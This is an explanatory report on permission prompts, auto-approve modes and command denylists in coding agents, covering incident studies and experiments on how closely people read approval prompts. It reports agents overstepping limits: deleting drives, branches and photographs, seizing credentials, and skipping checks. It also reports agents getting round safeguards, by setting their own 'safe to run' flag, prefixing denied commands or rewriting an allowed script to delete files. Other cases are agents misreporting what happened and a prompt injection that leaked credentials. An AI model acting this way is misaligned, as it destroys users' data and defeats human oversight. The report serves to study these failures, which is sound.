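# Permission prompts, auto-approve modes and command denylists in coding agents

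## What is a permission prompt, and which settings decide whether it appears?

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads and edits code and runs commands to complete a task described in ordinary language. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Amazon's Kiro and the code editor Cursor. These programs can work on a developer's own machine, where they can reach the developer's files, passwords and network connection, so their makers must decide which actions an agent may take alone and which need a person's consent. Agents usually get that consent through a permission prompt, in which the program stops, shows the user one action and waits for an answer. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found this kind of approval in 15 of them.

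### The loop

The language model only produces text, so it can't open a file or start a program by itself. Some of that text is a tool call, a proposal for one action such as reading a file or running a shell command (a typed instruction that starts a program). The ordinary software around the model, known as the harness, checks the proposal against its settings, then runs the action, refuses it, or shows the user a permission prompt. The result, such as file contents, an error message or a refusal, goes back to the model as text, and the model proposes its next tool call.

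In its documentation of permissions, Anthropic stresses that the harness enforces the rules and the model does not. Instructions in the conversation or in a project's instruction file affect what the model attempts, but they leave the harness's permissions as they were. So a developer who types "don't push anything yet" has influenced the model, while a developer who adds a rule against pushing has changed what can happen. (Auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions and takes such requests into account, is a partial exception.)

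### One task, step by step

Suppose a developer who has saved no rules asks Claude Code, in Manual mode, to fix a failing test in a JavaScript project. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the program in this mode prompts before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network.

The model starts by reading the test and the code under test. No prompt appears, because Manual mode lets the agent read files inside the working directory, the folder where the user started the session. Claude Code also treats a built-in set of shell commands as read-only, including `ls` (list files) and `grep` (search text), and normally runs them without a prompt.

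Next the model proposes `npm test`, which runs the project's tests. This command triggers a prompt because it is outside the read-only set. It runs whatever the project's test script contains, so it isn't necessarily harmless. Anthropic's example prompt is for this command and shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself, a note that it requires approval, and a choice of answers.

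The edit that repairs the code also triggers a prompt because it changes a file. If the repair needs a new library, the model proposes an `npm install` command, which triggers a prompt because it is another shell command outside the read-only set and downloads other people's code. Finally, the model proposes `git commit` to record the change and `git push` to send it to the team's shared repository. Each triggers a prompt because it alters something, but the harness lets `git status` run without one because that command only reports on the repository.

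That makes five prompts for a small repair, or six if the model reruns the tests to check its work. Wang and colleagues put the count in the dozens for a larger job, such as restructuring a login module. Most of the other settings exist to reduce the number of prompts.

### Deny, ask, allow

The oldest way to decide whether a permission prompt appears is to list commands. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes a scheme common to agents that work through a terminal. The harness first checks a denylist of commands that must not run. An allowlist names the commands that may run unattended, and any other command goes to an evaluator, typically the user.

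In Claude Code, a deny rule blocks a tool call, an ask rule forces a prompt, and an allow rule lets the call run without one. The harness checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. If no rule matches, the outcome depends on the session's permission mode.

A more specific rule gets no priority in this order. In Anthropic's example, a deny rule covers every command that begins with `aws` (Amazon's cloud tool), and an allow rule covers only `aws s3 ls`, which lists stored files. The deny rule still blocks `aws s3 ls`, so the user can't make an exception by writing a narrower allow rule. An ask rule also overrides a narrower allow rule. A deny rule in either the user's or the project's settings overrides an allow rule in the other. Kiro's *Permissions* describes a similar principle, that the most restrictive matching rule applies wherever it came from.

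A project's settings can come with its code, so someone who downloads a stranger's repository might also download the stranger's allow rules. Claude Code therefore doesn't apply a project's allow rules until the user accepts a dialog that lists them. It applies the project's deny and ask rules immediately, because those can only restrict what the agent does.

The word "denylist" has meant different things in different products. Claude Code refuses a command that matches its denylist. Cursor, which has since dropped its denylist, asked the user to approve a matching command instead of running it automatically, so the protection depended on the user reading the prompt.

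### How a rule matches a command

A Claude Code rule consists of a tool's name and, usually, a pattern in parentheses. `Bash(npm test)` applies to the shell tool, Bash, and matches only the command `npm test`. An asterisk stands for any text, including spaces, so `Bash(npm test *)` matches the command with or without further options.

The text before the asterisk determines how much a rule permits. `Bash(git log *)` permits viewing a project's history, while `Bash(git *)` permits every git command, including `git push`. A space before the asterisk also matters. `Bash(ls *)` matches `ls` and its options, while `Bash(ls*)` also matches `lsof`, a different program.

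One line of shell text can contain several commands, so a harness can't rely on matching only the start of the line. Claude Code and Kiro both split the line into its parts. Claude Code runs the line without prompting only if every part qualifies, and it applies a deny rule if any part matches. It prompts the user when it can't interpret a command or when the command is longer than 10,000 characters. Recent versions of Kiro block most commands they can't interpret and have the agent rewrite them, on the reasoning that users shouldn't approve something the harness couldn't check.

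Kiro's matching was cruder before version 1.0. According to Kiro's *Capability-based permissions*, it compared trusted commands by their opening words and searched for denylist entries anywhere in the text. To keep the agent from reading a secrets file, a user had to restrict each file-reading tool separately, and the agent could still read the file through any tool the user missed. Now one rule can cover all file-reading tools.

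Even with more careful parsing, rules still match only the text of a command, and as Chen and Lin point out, what the command does is settled only when it runs. Anthropic describes a deny or ask rule as covering the form of a command that Claude usually writes, and warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". Later sections cover how serious this gap is in practice.

### What the answers do

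The example prompt for `npm test` offers four answers. "Yes" approves this command once. "No" refuses it and usually stops the agent's turn, but if the user attaches a comment, the model receives it as the reason for the refusal and continues. Another option approves the command and switches the session to auto mode.

The remaining answer is "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". When the user chooses it, Claude Code writes an allow rule to a settings file at the root of the repository, and the rule applies to every later session in that repository. The asterisk makes the rule broader than the command on the screen, because it allows `npm test` to run with any options. When the user gives this answer for a line of several commands, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval, up to five. Approval for further file edits, by contrast, lasts only until the session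 ends.

Claude Code offers a lasting approval only when the prompt can display everything it would permit. Kiro's "Always allow" opens a form where the user chooses which pattern to allow and whether the rule lasts for the session, for the project or for all projects. The suggested pattern is broader than the command, so approving `git add` for one folder produces a suggestion that covers `git add` for anything, though the user can narrow it. In Cursor the equivalent button is "Add to allowlist", and as Cursor described it in May 2026, a command on that list skips both the prompt and the sandbox.

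Wang and colleagues object that lasting approvals of this sort only ever widen what an agent may do, with no principled way to narrow it again. This slightly overstates the problem in Claude Code, where users can see every saved rule with the `/permissions` command and delete them, though they have to remember to check.

### Approval and sandboxing

Approval determines whether an action may start. A sandbox is a boundary that the operating system places around a running command to limit what it can reach. An approved `npm test` outside a sandbox has the developer's full access to the machine. Inside a sandbox, the same command might run without approval but be unable to write outside the project folder.

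### From manual approval to no prompts

Permission modes determine what happens to tool calls that no rule covers. The four products use different names for similar settings, some of which correspond only loosely.

| Who or what approves | Claude Code | Cursor | Codex | Kiro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user, for most actions | Manual (`default`) | Allowlist, with an empty list | `untrusted`, with a read-only sandbox | Supervised |
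| File edits run; many commands still prompt | `acceptEdits` | No separate run mode | `untrusted`, with a writable workspace | Accept file changes (formerly Autopilot) |
| A model reviewer, for actions that need review | Auto mode | Auto-review | `auto_review` | Approve for me |
| Nobody | `bypassPermissions` | Run Everything | `--yolo` | `--trust-all-tools` |

Cursor's *Run Modes* says that Cursor deprecated its Ask Every Time mode on 22 May 2026 and that new users can get the same behaviour with an empty allowlist. The flag in Kiro's last row comes from Kiro's *Permissions migration*, which says it grants trust for the whole session.

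When fixing the failing test under `acceptEdits`, Claude Code makes the repair without a prompt but still prompts for the tests, the installation, the commit and the push. Despite its name, the mode also allows common file commands inside the working directory without a prompt, including those that move and delete files.

In auto mode, the agent may complete the whole task without a prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes this mode as "a middle path" between approving every file write and command and skipping permissions altogether. A second model reviews actions in the user's place. Its default rules allow installing packages that the project already declares and pushing to the repository in use, subject to checks on what the push contains. A team that wants a person to see each push can add an ask rule, which forces the prompt even in auto mode.

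Codex decides whether to prompt by combining an approval policy with a sandbox mode. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* described a preset called Auto, in which the agent edits files and runs commands inside a sandbox confined to the project, and the user sees a prompt when an action needs to go further. Editing a file or running ordinary tests doesn't trigger a prompt, but installing a new package from the internet or pushing commits does, because the sandbox has no network access by default. Cursor's Auto-review also runs commands in a sandbox where it can and limits prompts to actions that need to leave it. However, its sandbox's default network list includes the main JavaScript package registry, so installing a package from there can proceed without a prompt.

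A session without prompts can also be strict. Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode blocks any action that would otherwise trigger a prompt, which suits automated runs where nobody is present to answer. Codex's `never` policy turns off approval prompts but keeps the chosen sandbox. Its `--yolo` alias removes both, and developers often call any setting that skips permissions this way "YOLO mode".

Claude Code's version, `bypassPermissions`, keeps some checks. Deny rules still block actions, and ask rules still bring up a prompt, as do certain deletions by default, such as removing the user's entire home directory. Allow rules have no effect because everything else already runs. Anthropic warns that the mode gives no protection against prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions for the agent in material it reads, and recommends using the mode only inside an isolated container or virtual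 machine.

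## What are the prompts meant to prevent?

An agent can do damage for different reasons, and a person reading a prompt would need different knowledge to catch each one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) lists four: the agent goes further than the user wanted, it misjudges what an action will affect, it follows instructions that an outsider planted in something it read, or the model has a goal of its own.

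### Four causes of a dangerous action

Anthropic calls the first cause overeager behavior. The agent understands the user's goal and works towards it, but takes a step the user wouldn't have approved, such as using a credential it found. Anthropic attributes three incidents in its internal log of agent incidents to this cause. In one, the agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted remote git branches (lines of work stored on a shared server). In another, it uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token, which works much like a password, to an internal computing cluster. In the third, it attempted migrations, which change how a database is organised, on a live production database.

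In one example adapted from the log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to select some of them and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. In other examples, an agent that hit a login error searched configuration files for other tokens, and an agent whose deployment failed a preliminary check tried again with an option that skips the check. These commands would have done what the agent expected, but nobody had authorized them. A prompt is well suited to catching this because the user knows what the request meant.

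In an honest mistake, the agent is wrong about the facts, such as when it takes a shared resource for a test copy or somebody else's branch for its own. In the closest example in Anthropic's post, a user typed "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a cluster. The agent looked up the jobs there and tried to delete the one with the most similar name, although it could have belonged to a colleague. This could also count as overeagerness, since the agent guessed when it could have asked. A prompt is less reliable against such mistakes. It helps if the user notices that the job's name is wrong, but a user who also believes that a live database is a test copy will approve the command.

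The third cause is prompt injection, though Anthropic's post gives no incident of this kind from the log. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) lists a public report that a poisoned web page caused Antigravity, Google's coding agent, to read a credentials file and send the credentials to an attacker's server. A user might catch this without seeing the poisoned page, because sending passwords to an unfamiliar address has nothing to do with the task. Anthropic makes the same point about its model reviewer, since such an upload conflicts with what the user asked for, whatever prompted it.

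The last cause is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not currently see this in practice. But misalignment is hard to separate from overeagerness. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the document that reports a model's test results), Anthropic counted "overly agentic behavior" when operating a computer among the misaligned behaviors that had increased. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes another Anthropic passage about the same model, which mentions unauthorised emails and "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal use. That sounds much like the agent that went looking for tokens after a login error, so the same action can count as excess helpfulness in an engineering post and as mild misalignment in a safety assessment.

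Anthropic's later assessments of the fourth cause remain reassuring, though the company is judging its own products. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reported no new concerning alignment properties in that model and rated the risk from the more capable Claude Fable 5 as very low.

The distinctions between the four causes matter less for the harness, because Anthropic's response to all of them is to block the action. Blocking a deletion prevents the harm regardless of why the model proposed it.

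### What 290 public reports describe

Evidence from outside the companies comes mostly from users who complained. Zhong and colleagues, most of them at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between 2024 and 2026. They found 205 in GitHub issues, where users publicly report software problems. The others came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US government's National Vulnerability Database of software flaws (11). They excluded cases where the agent correctly carried out a destructive action the user had explicitly requested. They kept only the earliest report of each event, although one drive deletion, described below, seems to appear twice.

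Zhong and colleagues classed 158 reports as incidents with confirmed damage, 49 as exploits, in which somebody demonstrated a way to attack, and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. Some reports are feature requests, including one for plain-language warnings on destructive commands, and some complain that an agent asks for approval too often.

The study also recorded what went wrong in the 207 incidents and exploits. The most common unwanted operation was writing to files (44%), for example replacing working code with a placeholder. Deletion made up 39% and leaking secrets 17%. In 42% of reports the damage reached beyond the project folder, and in 40% the user couldn't fully undo it. Each percentage leaves out reports that lack the relevant detail. Most users noticed the damage at once, but that didn't help them recover files that had no backup.

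Zhong and colleagues then assigned causes to all 290 reports. They traced 58% of the reports to the model, 78% to the harness and 36% to the user's review. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one report could have several causes. For example, a single accident might involve a bad command, a harness with no rule against it and a user who had turned the prompts off.

Accidents far outnumber attacks in this collection. In 130 reports, the model took an action the user hadn't requested, while 21 involve prompt injection. Anthropic's log also suggests that accidents are more common. But credential theft may leave no sign that a user would notice, so public complaints probably undercount attacks.

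Of the 105 reports involving user review, 80 involved automatic approval. The user had switched to a skip-permissions mode, chosen a lasting approval or otherwise handed over the decision, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, the prompt was uninformative. Some prompts contained scripts too long or tangled for even an experienced developer to follow, and one user complained that Codex displayed only the first of several chained commands. The two counts total 111, so at least six reports belong to both groups. Users who can't understand the prompts may see little reason to keep answering them one by one.

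Some of the 80 reports may describe a weakness that had hurt nobody, since the count draws on the whole collection, so the total is not a count of accidents that a prompt would have prevented. Zhong and colleagues also use the study to argue for their own file system, which holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them, and this purpose may have shaped the study's categories. Individual cases show better what a prompt could have done, at least where the approval setting is known.

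### The Antigravity drive deletion

A user of Antigravity lost the contents of an entire drive on 27 November 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* (2026). Windows Central's *This is a critical failure on my part* reports that he had asked the agent to clear the cache of an app he was building so that he could restart the server, and the agent deleted everything on his D: drive. It had used an option that suppresses the operating system's confirmation request, and recovery software failed to restore his media files. Google said it was aware of the report and was investigating.

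The user had Turbo mode on. He named it in the title of the video he posted as evidence, and PiunikaWeb (2025) also reports it. Turbo runs terminal commands without asking, except those on a denylist that the user can configure. TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* confirms that no prompt appeared. The user said online that he was a casual developer trying out the product, and that nothing during setup had suggested backups or an isolated environment.

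A prompt would probably have helped save the drive, though this is uncertain because accounts of the deletion differ. The AI Incident Database records a command aimed at the top level of the drive. A user who had asked the agent to clear one project's cache would have had a fair chance of spotting that, although a casual developer might not have known how to read the command. Zhong and colleagues, however, attribute the deletion to a bug in the handling of quotation marks around the file path. If they are right, the command on the screen could have named the correct folder and still erased the drive, and even a careful reader might have approved it.

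The same entry in their list gives another reason why no prompt appeared, a flag called `SafeToAutoRun` that marks a command as safe to run unattended. It's unclear why the flag would matter in Turbo mode, which shouldn't need it. The flag also appears in *Antigravity is ....., pretends it panics*, a post on Google's developer forum by a user who lost uncommitted work to a git command. When asked why, the agent said it had wrongly assumed the command was safe and set the flag itself, bypassing the prompt.

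An agent's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence. In 11% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it gave a false account of what had happened. But if this explanation is accurate, the design had a serious flaw. A prompt is most useful when the model is wrong about what a command will do, and the same error would have led the model to decide that no prompt was necessary.

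### Two cases with different settings

In another case from the collection, the prompts did appear. Claude repeatedly proposed deleting configuration files while working with a user, who approved each deletion without reading the prompt. More prompts would not have helped. The next section covers how often users approve prompts without reading them.

In a contrasting case, Codex deleted a user's personal photographs over two days while running in full-auto mode. The project's instruction file restricted deletions to the project folder, but the harness doesn't enforce that file. Prompts look much more likely to have helped here than in the previous case, because the deletions went on so long that the user would have had many chances to notice the problem and needed to notice it only once. Both accounts come from the users' own posts.

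### Why the reports give no rate of harm

*CRITICAL BUG*, another post on Google's developer forum, describes an Antigravity agent wiping a computer's C: drive on 21 July 2026. People still report such losses, but we can't estimate how likely they are from these reports because nobody counts the sessions that end without incident. Zhong and colleagues put the number of people using coding agents in the millions. With that many users, 158 confirmed incidents might be a tiny fraction of the damage or most of it.

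Because the total is missing, we also can't tell from these reports how much riskier automatic approval is. It was involved in 80 of the 290 reports, or about 28%. Automatic approval would be heavily over-represented in the reports if only 5% of all sessions used it, but not if about 28% did. Products are hard to compare for the same reason. The collection has 97 reports about Claude Code and 37 about Cursor, but the difference may only reflect how many people use each one and where they complain.

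Cases where a prompt worked are also largely missing from the record, because a user who reads a dangerous command and answers "No" has lost nothing and has little reason to write about it. To test auto mode, Anthropic assembled 52 real overeager actions from its employees' sessions, including some that employees had refused to allow. So people do sometimes stop an agent in time, but the 52 examples don't show how many similar actions got through.

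Anthropic can see far more of what happens in ordinary use than outside researchers can, but its published figures don't show how often an ordinary session ends in damage. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) grades the harm in sessions from May and June 2026, using only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged for review, on accounts that had agreed to data use. These figures allow a comparison between approval modes among flagged sessions.

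## Do people read the prompts they approve?

Users of coding agents approve nearly every prompt they see. Anthropic reported an approval rate in Claude Code of 93% in March 2026 and 97% in August. In one week of interactive sessions in the command-line version of Amazon's Kiro, users approved 97.1% of requests (Giri and Raina, 2026, *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*).

Anthropic takes an approval rate this high as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

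These rates cover only the prompts that appeared. Kiro asked for permission before 15.8% of tool calls, so users refused roughly one in 220 of all tool calls. In 13.4% of sessions, the user had trusted every tool from the start, so the approval rate leaves out many of the people most willing to let the agent do anything. It also leaves out commands that a user has already allowed permanently, which are often the most routine ones. The rate would be higher if these actions counted as approvals.

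Anthropic doesn't explain why its figure rose from 93% to 97%. Users may have become less careful between March and August, the agent may have proposed fewer objectionable commands, or Anthropic may have counted differently.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

If 10 of every 1,000 prompts were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would refuse those 10 and approve the other 990. That 99% approval rate is higher than the rate in either product. The table uses invented numbers to compare this reviewer with three others.

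| Reviewer | Dangerous commands refused, of 10 | Harmless commands refused, of 990 | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything and refuses only danger | 10 | 0 | 99% |
| Reads everything and also refuses 20 harmless commands as unhelpful | 10 | 20 | 97% |
| Reads nothing and refuses 30 prompts at random | 0.3 on average | 29.7 on average | 97% |
| Reads nothing and approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

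Two of these reviewers have the approval rate that Anthropic reported in August. One catches every dangerous command and the other catches almost none.

The same point can be put as a formula. Let *d* be the share of prompts that are dangerous, *c* the share of dangerous prompts that the user refuses, and *h* the share of harmless prompts that the user refuses. Then:

refusal rate = *d* × *c* + (1 − *d*) × *h*

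For safety, the important number is *c*. A vendor can't calculate it from the refusal rate without also knowing *d* and *h*, but the refusal rate and *d* are enough to set an upper limit. If users refuse 3% of prompts and 10% of prompts are dangerous, they catch at most 30% of the dangerous ones, even if they never refuse a harmless one. If 3% or fewer are dangerous, users could be catching all of them.

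Kiro uses a model reviewer to approve actions in the user's place. Giri and Raina report that in a week of internal use at Amazon, roughly 97% of the actions it reviewed needed no answer from the user. It passed about 2% to the user and blocked under 1%. The actions and users differed from those in the other sample, so the two 97% figures aren't directly comparable. Still, this figure alone doesn't suggest that the model failed to read the commands.

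Refusals are also an imperfect sign of caution, because people refuse for reasons unrelated to danger. Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked developers why they step in while an agent is working (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). The most common reason, chosen by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while 34% chose a risky or destructive command. Claude Code users refuse 3% of prompts, and some of those refusals are probably meant to redirect the agent.

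A high approval rate is poor evidence that users trust their agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. It argues that vendors shouldn't treat repeated approvals as proof that a user wants the agent to make the same decision without asking in future.

### Why users reject more plans than commands

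Claude Code also asks for approval when it presents a plan. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests for individual permissions.

The contrast shows that Claude Code users don't simply accept whatever appears on the screen. Many of them evidently read plans and are willing to reject them. Anthropic takes this as evidence that users scrutinize plans more than commands, and that may well be true.

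But a plan also gives the user more to object to. A developer might reject a safe plan because it rewrites too much code, uses the wrong library or leaves out a step. A request to run `npm test` gives them few such reasons to refuse. In the formula, *h* should be much higher for plans, since people refuse harmless plans that they don't like. A difference between 39% and 3% could appear even if users read both with equal care.

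Once a user has read and accepted a plan, many later prompts are for steps the user already expects. Approving those quickly is reasonable, at least until a command departs from the plan.

### The planted-command experiment

Measuring attention more directly requires knowing in advance which prompts are dangerous, so Anthropic planted dangerous prompts in a coding study. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior was being measured.

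Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 planted commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's model reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the model alone blocked 800 commands and the testers alone refused 6. By subtraction, both objected to 137 commands and neither objected to 110.

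| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Model reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The gap is too large to be due to chance, because with so many testers the sampling error on the 13.6% figure is only about two percentage points either way.

The table also shows that testers refused 6 of the 116 dangerous commands the model allowed. With a person as a second check behind the model, the two together would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, raising the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

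If the testers' answers had been unrelated to the model's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. They refused fewer, which suggests that the commands the model missed were also harder for people to recognise. The most likely explanation is that some planted commands were less obviously dangerous than others, although Anthropic describes them all as clearly dangerous and gives no examples.

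About one in ten commands (110) got past both the tester and the model. Writing about the experiment on his blog in August 2026, software developer Simon Willison agreed that people asked to click "OK" every few steps won't behave safely. He also pointed out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands run.

### Would developers do better on their own machines?

The testers had little to lose, because a bad command in a test environment can't delete their photographs or leak their employer's passwords. Some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could do harm. Developers working on their own projects might read the prompts more carefully. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which often makes people more careful. It isn't clear which effect was stronger.

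It is also unclear how skilled the testers were. Anthropic's article calls them "paid professional testers", but the caption of its chart, which Willison reproduces, calls them "paid developers". A person who can't interpret a shell command may read it closely and still approve it. If many testers were in that position, the experiment measured comprehension as well as attention. The distinction doesn't change how safe a real session is, but it affects the remedy, because a clearer prompt could help someone who reads a command without understanding it.

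Each tester saw only one planted command, so the 13.6% could mean that about one tester in seven reads every prompt, that every tester reads about one prompt in seven, or something in between. In the first case, prompts would protect careful developers well. Anthropic wrote in its March post that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. The experiment measured an average, so a particular developer can't use it to judge how well they would do.

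There is also no figure for how often the testers refused harmless commands, so we can't tell how well they distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones. A tester who refused 13.6% of all prompts at random would have achieved the same score. The testers probably didn't do this, because ordinary Claude Code users refuse only 3% of prompts, but the published results don't rule it out. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares four prompt designs. Its 80 volunteers made 12 decisions each, and the study examines their answers to both unsafe and legitimate requests, so it can measure both wrong approvals and wrong refusals.

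Anthropic sells the product that performed better, commissioned the experiment, and published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default. An outside vendor recorded the testers' answers, but readers can't check how dangerous the commands looked or how much experience the testers had.

These are good reasons to doubt that 13.6% is the right number for working developers, but weaker reasons to doubt the general finding. If developers on their own machines were three times as likely as the testers to catch dangerous commands, they would still approve about 59% of them.

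### How much of the problem is fatigue?

Anthropic calls it approval fatigue when people stop paying close attention as they approve more prompts. The experiment provides some evidence of this. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The model reviewer's results did not change with session length.

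By the later stage, the testers were refusing dangerous commands almost as rarely as ordinary users refuse commands of any kind. The two groups differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the testers were reading very little after 50 prompts. Developers can easily reach that number. Anthropic says they have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day when responding to prompts.

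The decline may look steeper than it is. Each tester met one planted command, so the figures compare different people, and Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when the command appeared. If the command's position among the prompts was random, the comparison is fair. But if the command appeared after a fixed time, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would have been the fastest to click, and they might have been careless from the start.

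Fatigue explains only part of the failure. Early in a session, when the testers had seen relatively few prompts, about 83% of them still approved the dangerous command. They may have learned the habit of approving prompts in their previous work, or they may not have understood what they were reading. On these figures, cutting the number of prompts from 50 to 5 would not make most users reliable reviewers.

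*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) uses a simulation to reach a related conclusion, that having fewer prompts helps only if the remaining ones are the ones that matter. It models sessions of ten tasks in which each prompt makes the next approval more likely, and compares several policies for deciding when to ask. The simulation assumes various strengths of this fatigue rather than measuring it in people, and the ranking of the policies changed with those assumptions.

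The problem is older than coding agents. Wu and colleagues cite a 2012 study of Android permissions by Felt and colleagues as evidence that displaying a request doesn't ensure that users understand it. They also cite a 2015 brain-imaging study by Anderson and colleagues for the finding that people pay less attention to a computer warning as it is repeated.

### What developers say about their own habits

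The experiment observed behavior in an artificial setting. Wu and colleagues, at North Carolina State University and the University of Oklahoma, instead asked developers about their ordinary work, in a survey that ran for five weeks in August and September 2026. They recruited current users of coding agents through social media posts, referrals and Prolific, a service that supplies paid research participants. Participants could receive six dollars.

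Wu and colleagues kept 203 of 583 submissions. They first removed 122 for reasons such as duplicate answers, failed attention checks and missing sections. Five of those 122 identified themselves as bots or language models. Completion times among people recruited through social media and referrals fell into a fast group and a slow group, so the researchers removed 251 responses from these recruits that took less than 13 minutes. They removed seven more after a manual review, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

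This screening probably removed many fake responses, but it may also have removed real developers who answer questions quickly. If those developers also answer permission prompts quickly, the survey would overstate how careful developers are.

The remaining respondents lived in 25 countries, with almost 64% in the United States. Half used agents daily, and 79% used Claude Code. The sample wasn't designed to represent all developers.

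The main question was how often respondents approved seven types of agent action without close review. Overall, 64% said they did so often or very often for at least one type. The share was lowest for reading secrets or other sensitive files, at 21%, and highest for using the internet, external services or connected tools, at 36%.

For each type of action, fewer than half of those who answered reported frequently approving it without close review. The 64% figure is higher because it counts anyone who did so for at least one of the seven types. Still, 21% is a large share for files that may contain passwords.

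Wu and colleagues also examined whether people who review code carefully look as closely at the actions they approve. About half the respondents (105) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 65 of the 97 (67%) less careful code reviewers. The difference was small enough to be due to chance.

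One possible reason is that the two tasks differ. A reviewer can examine finished code in a diff and return to it later. To answer a permission prompt, a user has to predict what an action will do, often in the middle of other work, and the action's effects may never appear in the code. Developers who inspected diffs reported closer review of four types of action, including destructive commands and reading secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, but people who inspect diffs may also be more careful in general.

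Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also more often approved the remaining prompts without close review. This was true in 48 of 77 pairings of a type of development work with a type of action. The correlations were weak to moderate, but all were positive.

### Awareness of incidents

Respondents who knew about the risks weren't more careful with approvals either. Of the 147 who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or concerning practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who knew of none.

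Heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more prompts, so Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long respondents had used agents, and for how they were recruited. The odds of frequent approval without close review were still about 2.8 times as high among respondents aware of incidents, though the 95% confidence interval is wide (1.3 to 5.8).

The survey took place at one point in time, so it can't show that learning about an incident makes people careless. People may have already been approving prompts without reading them, and seen more things go wrong as a result. The question also covered problems such as passwords written into generated code, which a developer could know about without thinking that permission prompts matter.

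Another possibility is that these developers rely on watching the agent. In the survey, 57% said they monitored its output and stepped in when needed. Usage data from Claude Code fits this explanation. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users who had run about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with about 5% for new users.

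A user who watches an agent work can stop it when it is slowly taking the wrong approach. Watching is much less useful against a command that deletes files or sends out a password in under a second, because the user sees the problem only after the damage is done.

### The limits of self-report

The survey measures what developers believe about their habits. Wu and colleagues asked about the past month or the most recent typical month, but people may not remember how closely they read a routine prompt. Respondents may also have been reluctant to admit carelessness, even in an anonymous survey. Both problems could make the reported share too low.

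Approving a command without close review is sometimes reasonable. A developer who has seen the same test command a hundred times has little reason to study it again, so Wu and colleagues treat quick approval as a habit rather than an error. The survey didn't ask about allowlists, and agents differ in what they prompt for. Two respondents with identical attitudes could give different answers because one had already allowed routine commands and saw prompts only for unusual ones.

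## Why did Cursor drop its denylist, and what went wrong with Claude Code's deny rules?

If people approve most prompts without reading them closely, a harness could prompt them only for commands they consider dangerous. Cursor's denylist worked this way until July 2025. Security researchers found ways to bypass both this list and Claude Code's stricter deny rules, and the two vendors responded differently.

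### What Cursor's denylist did

In Cursor's auto-run mode, the agent could run commands without asking, except those on the user's denylist, which still required approval. Backslash Security's *The Denylist Delusion* (2025) describes the denylist's purpose as limiting the damage from an agent that goes rogue.

Some users kept a denylist just to stop the agent from being a nuisance. In *Agent Bypasses Denylist*, posted in July 2025, a Cursor 1.2.1 user called tumeden described keeping a large denylist so that every other tool call could run automatically. It included npm, the JavaScript package tool, because the agent kept trying to start the project's server at unwanted moments. One day the agent started the server anyway, without a prompt. It had written the command with other text in front of the program's name, and nothing in the post suggests an attack.

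A likely explanation comes from another forum thread, *IMPORTANT*, where one participant wrote that Cursor compared the list with the opening words of a command, so a listed program later in the line wouldn't match. The participant had used the denylist for months without trouble, but warned that Cursor couldn't fully enforce it because the model sometimes tried to work around it.

The user who started that thread had run into such a workaround. They had put the commands for deleting and moving files on the denylist, and they refused the deletions when prompted. The agent then rewrote a script the user had already allowed so that it also deleted files. The user recovered the files from the last git commit. The denylist had caught the delete commands, but refusing them blocked only one way of deleting the files.

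### Backslash's report

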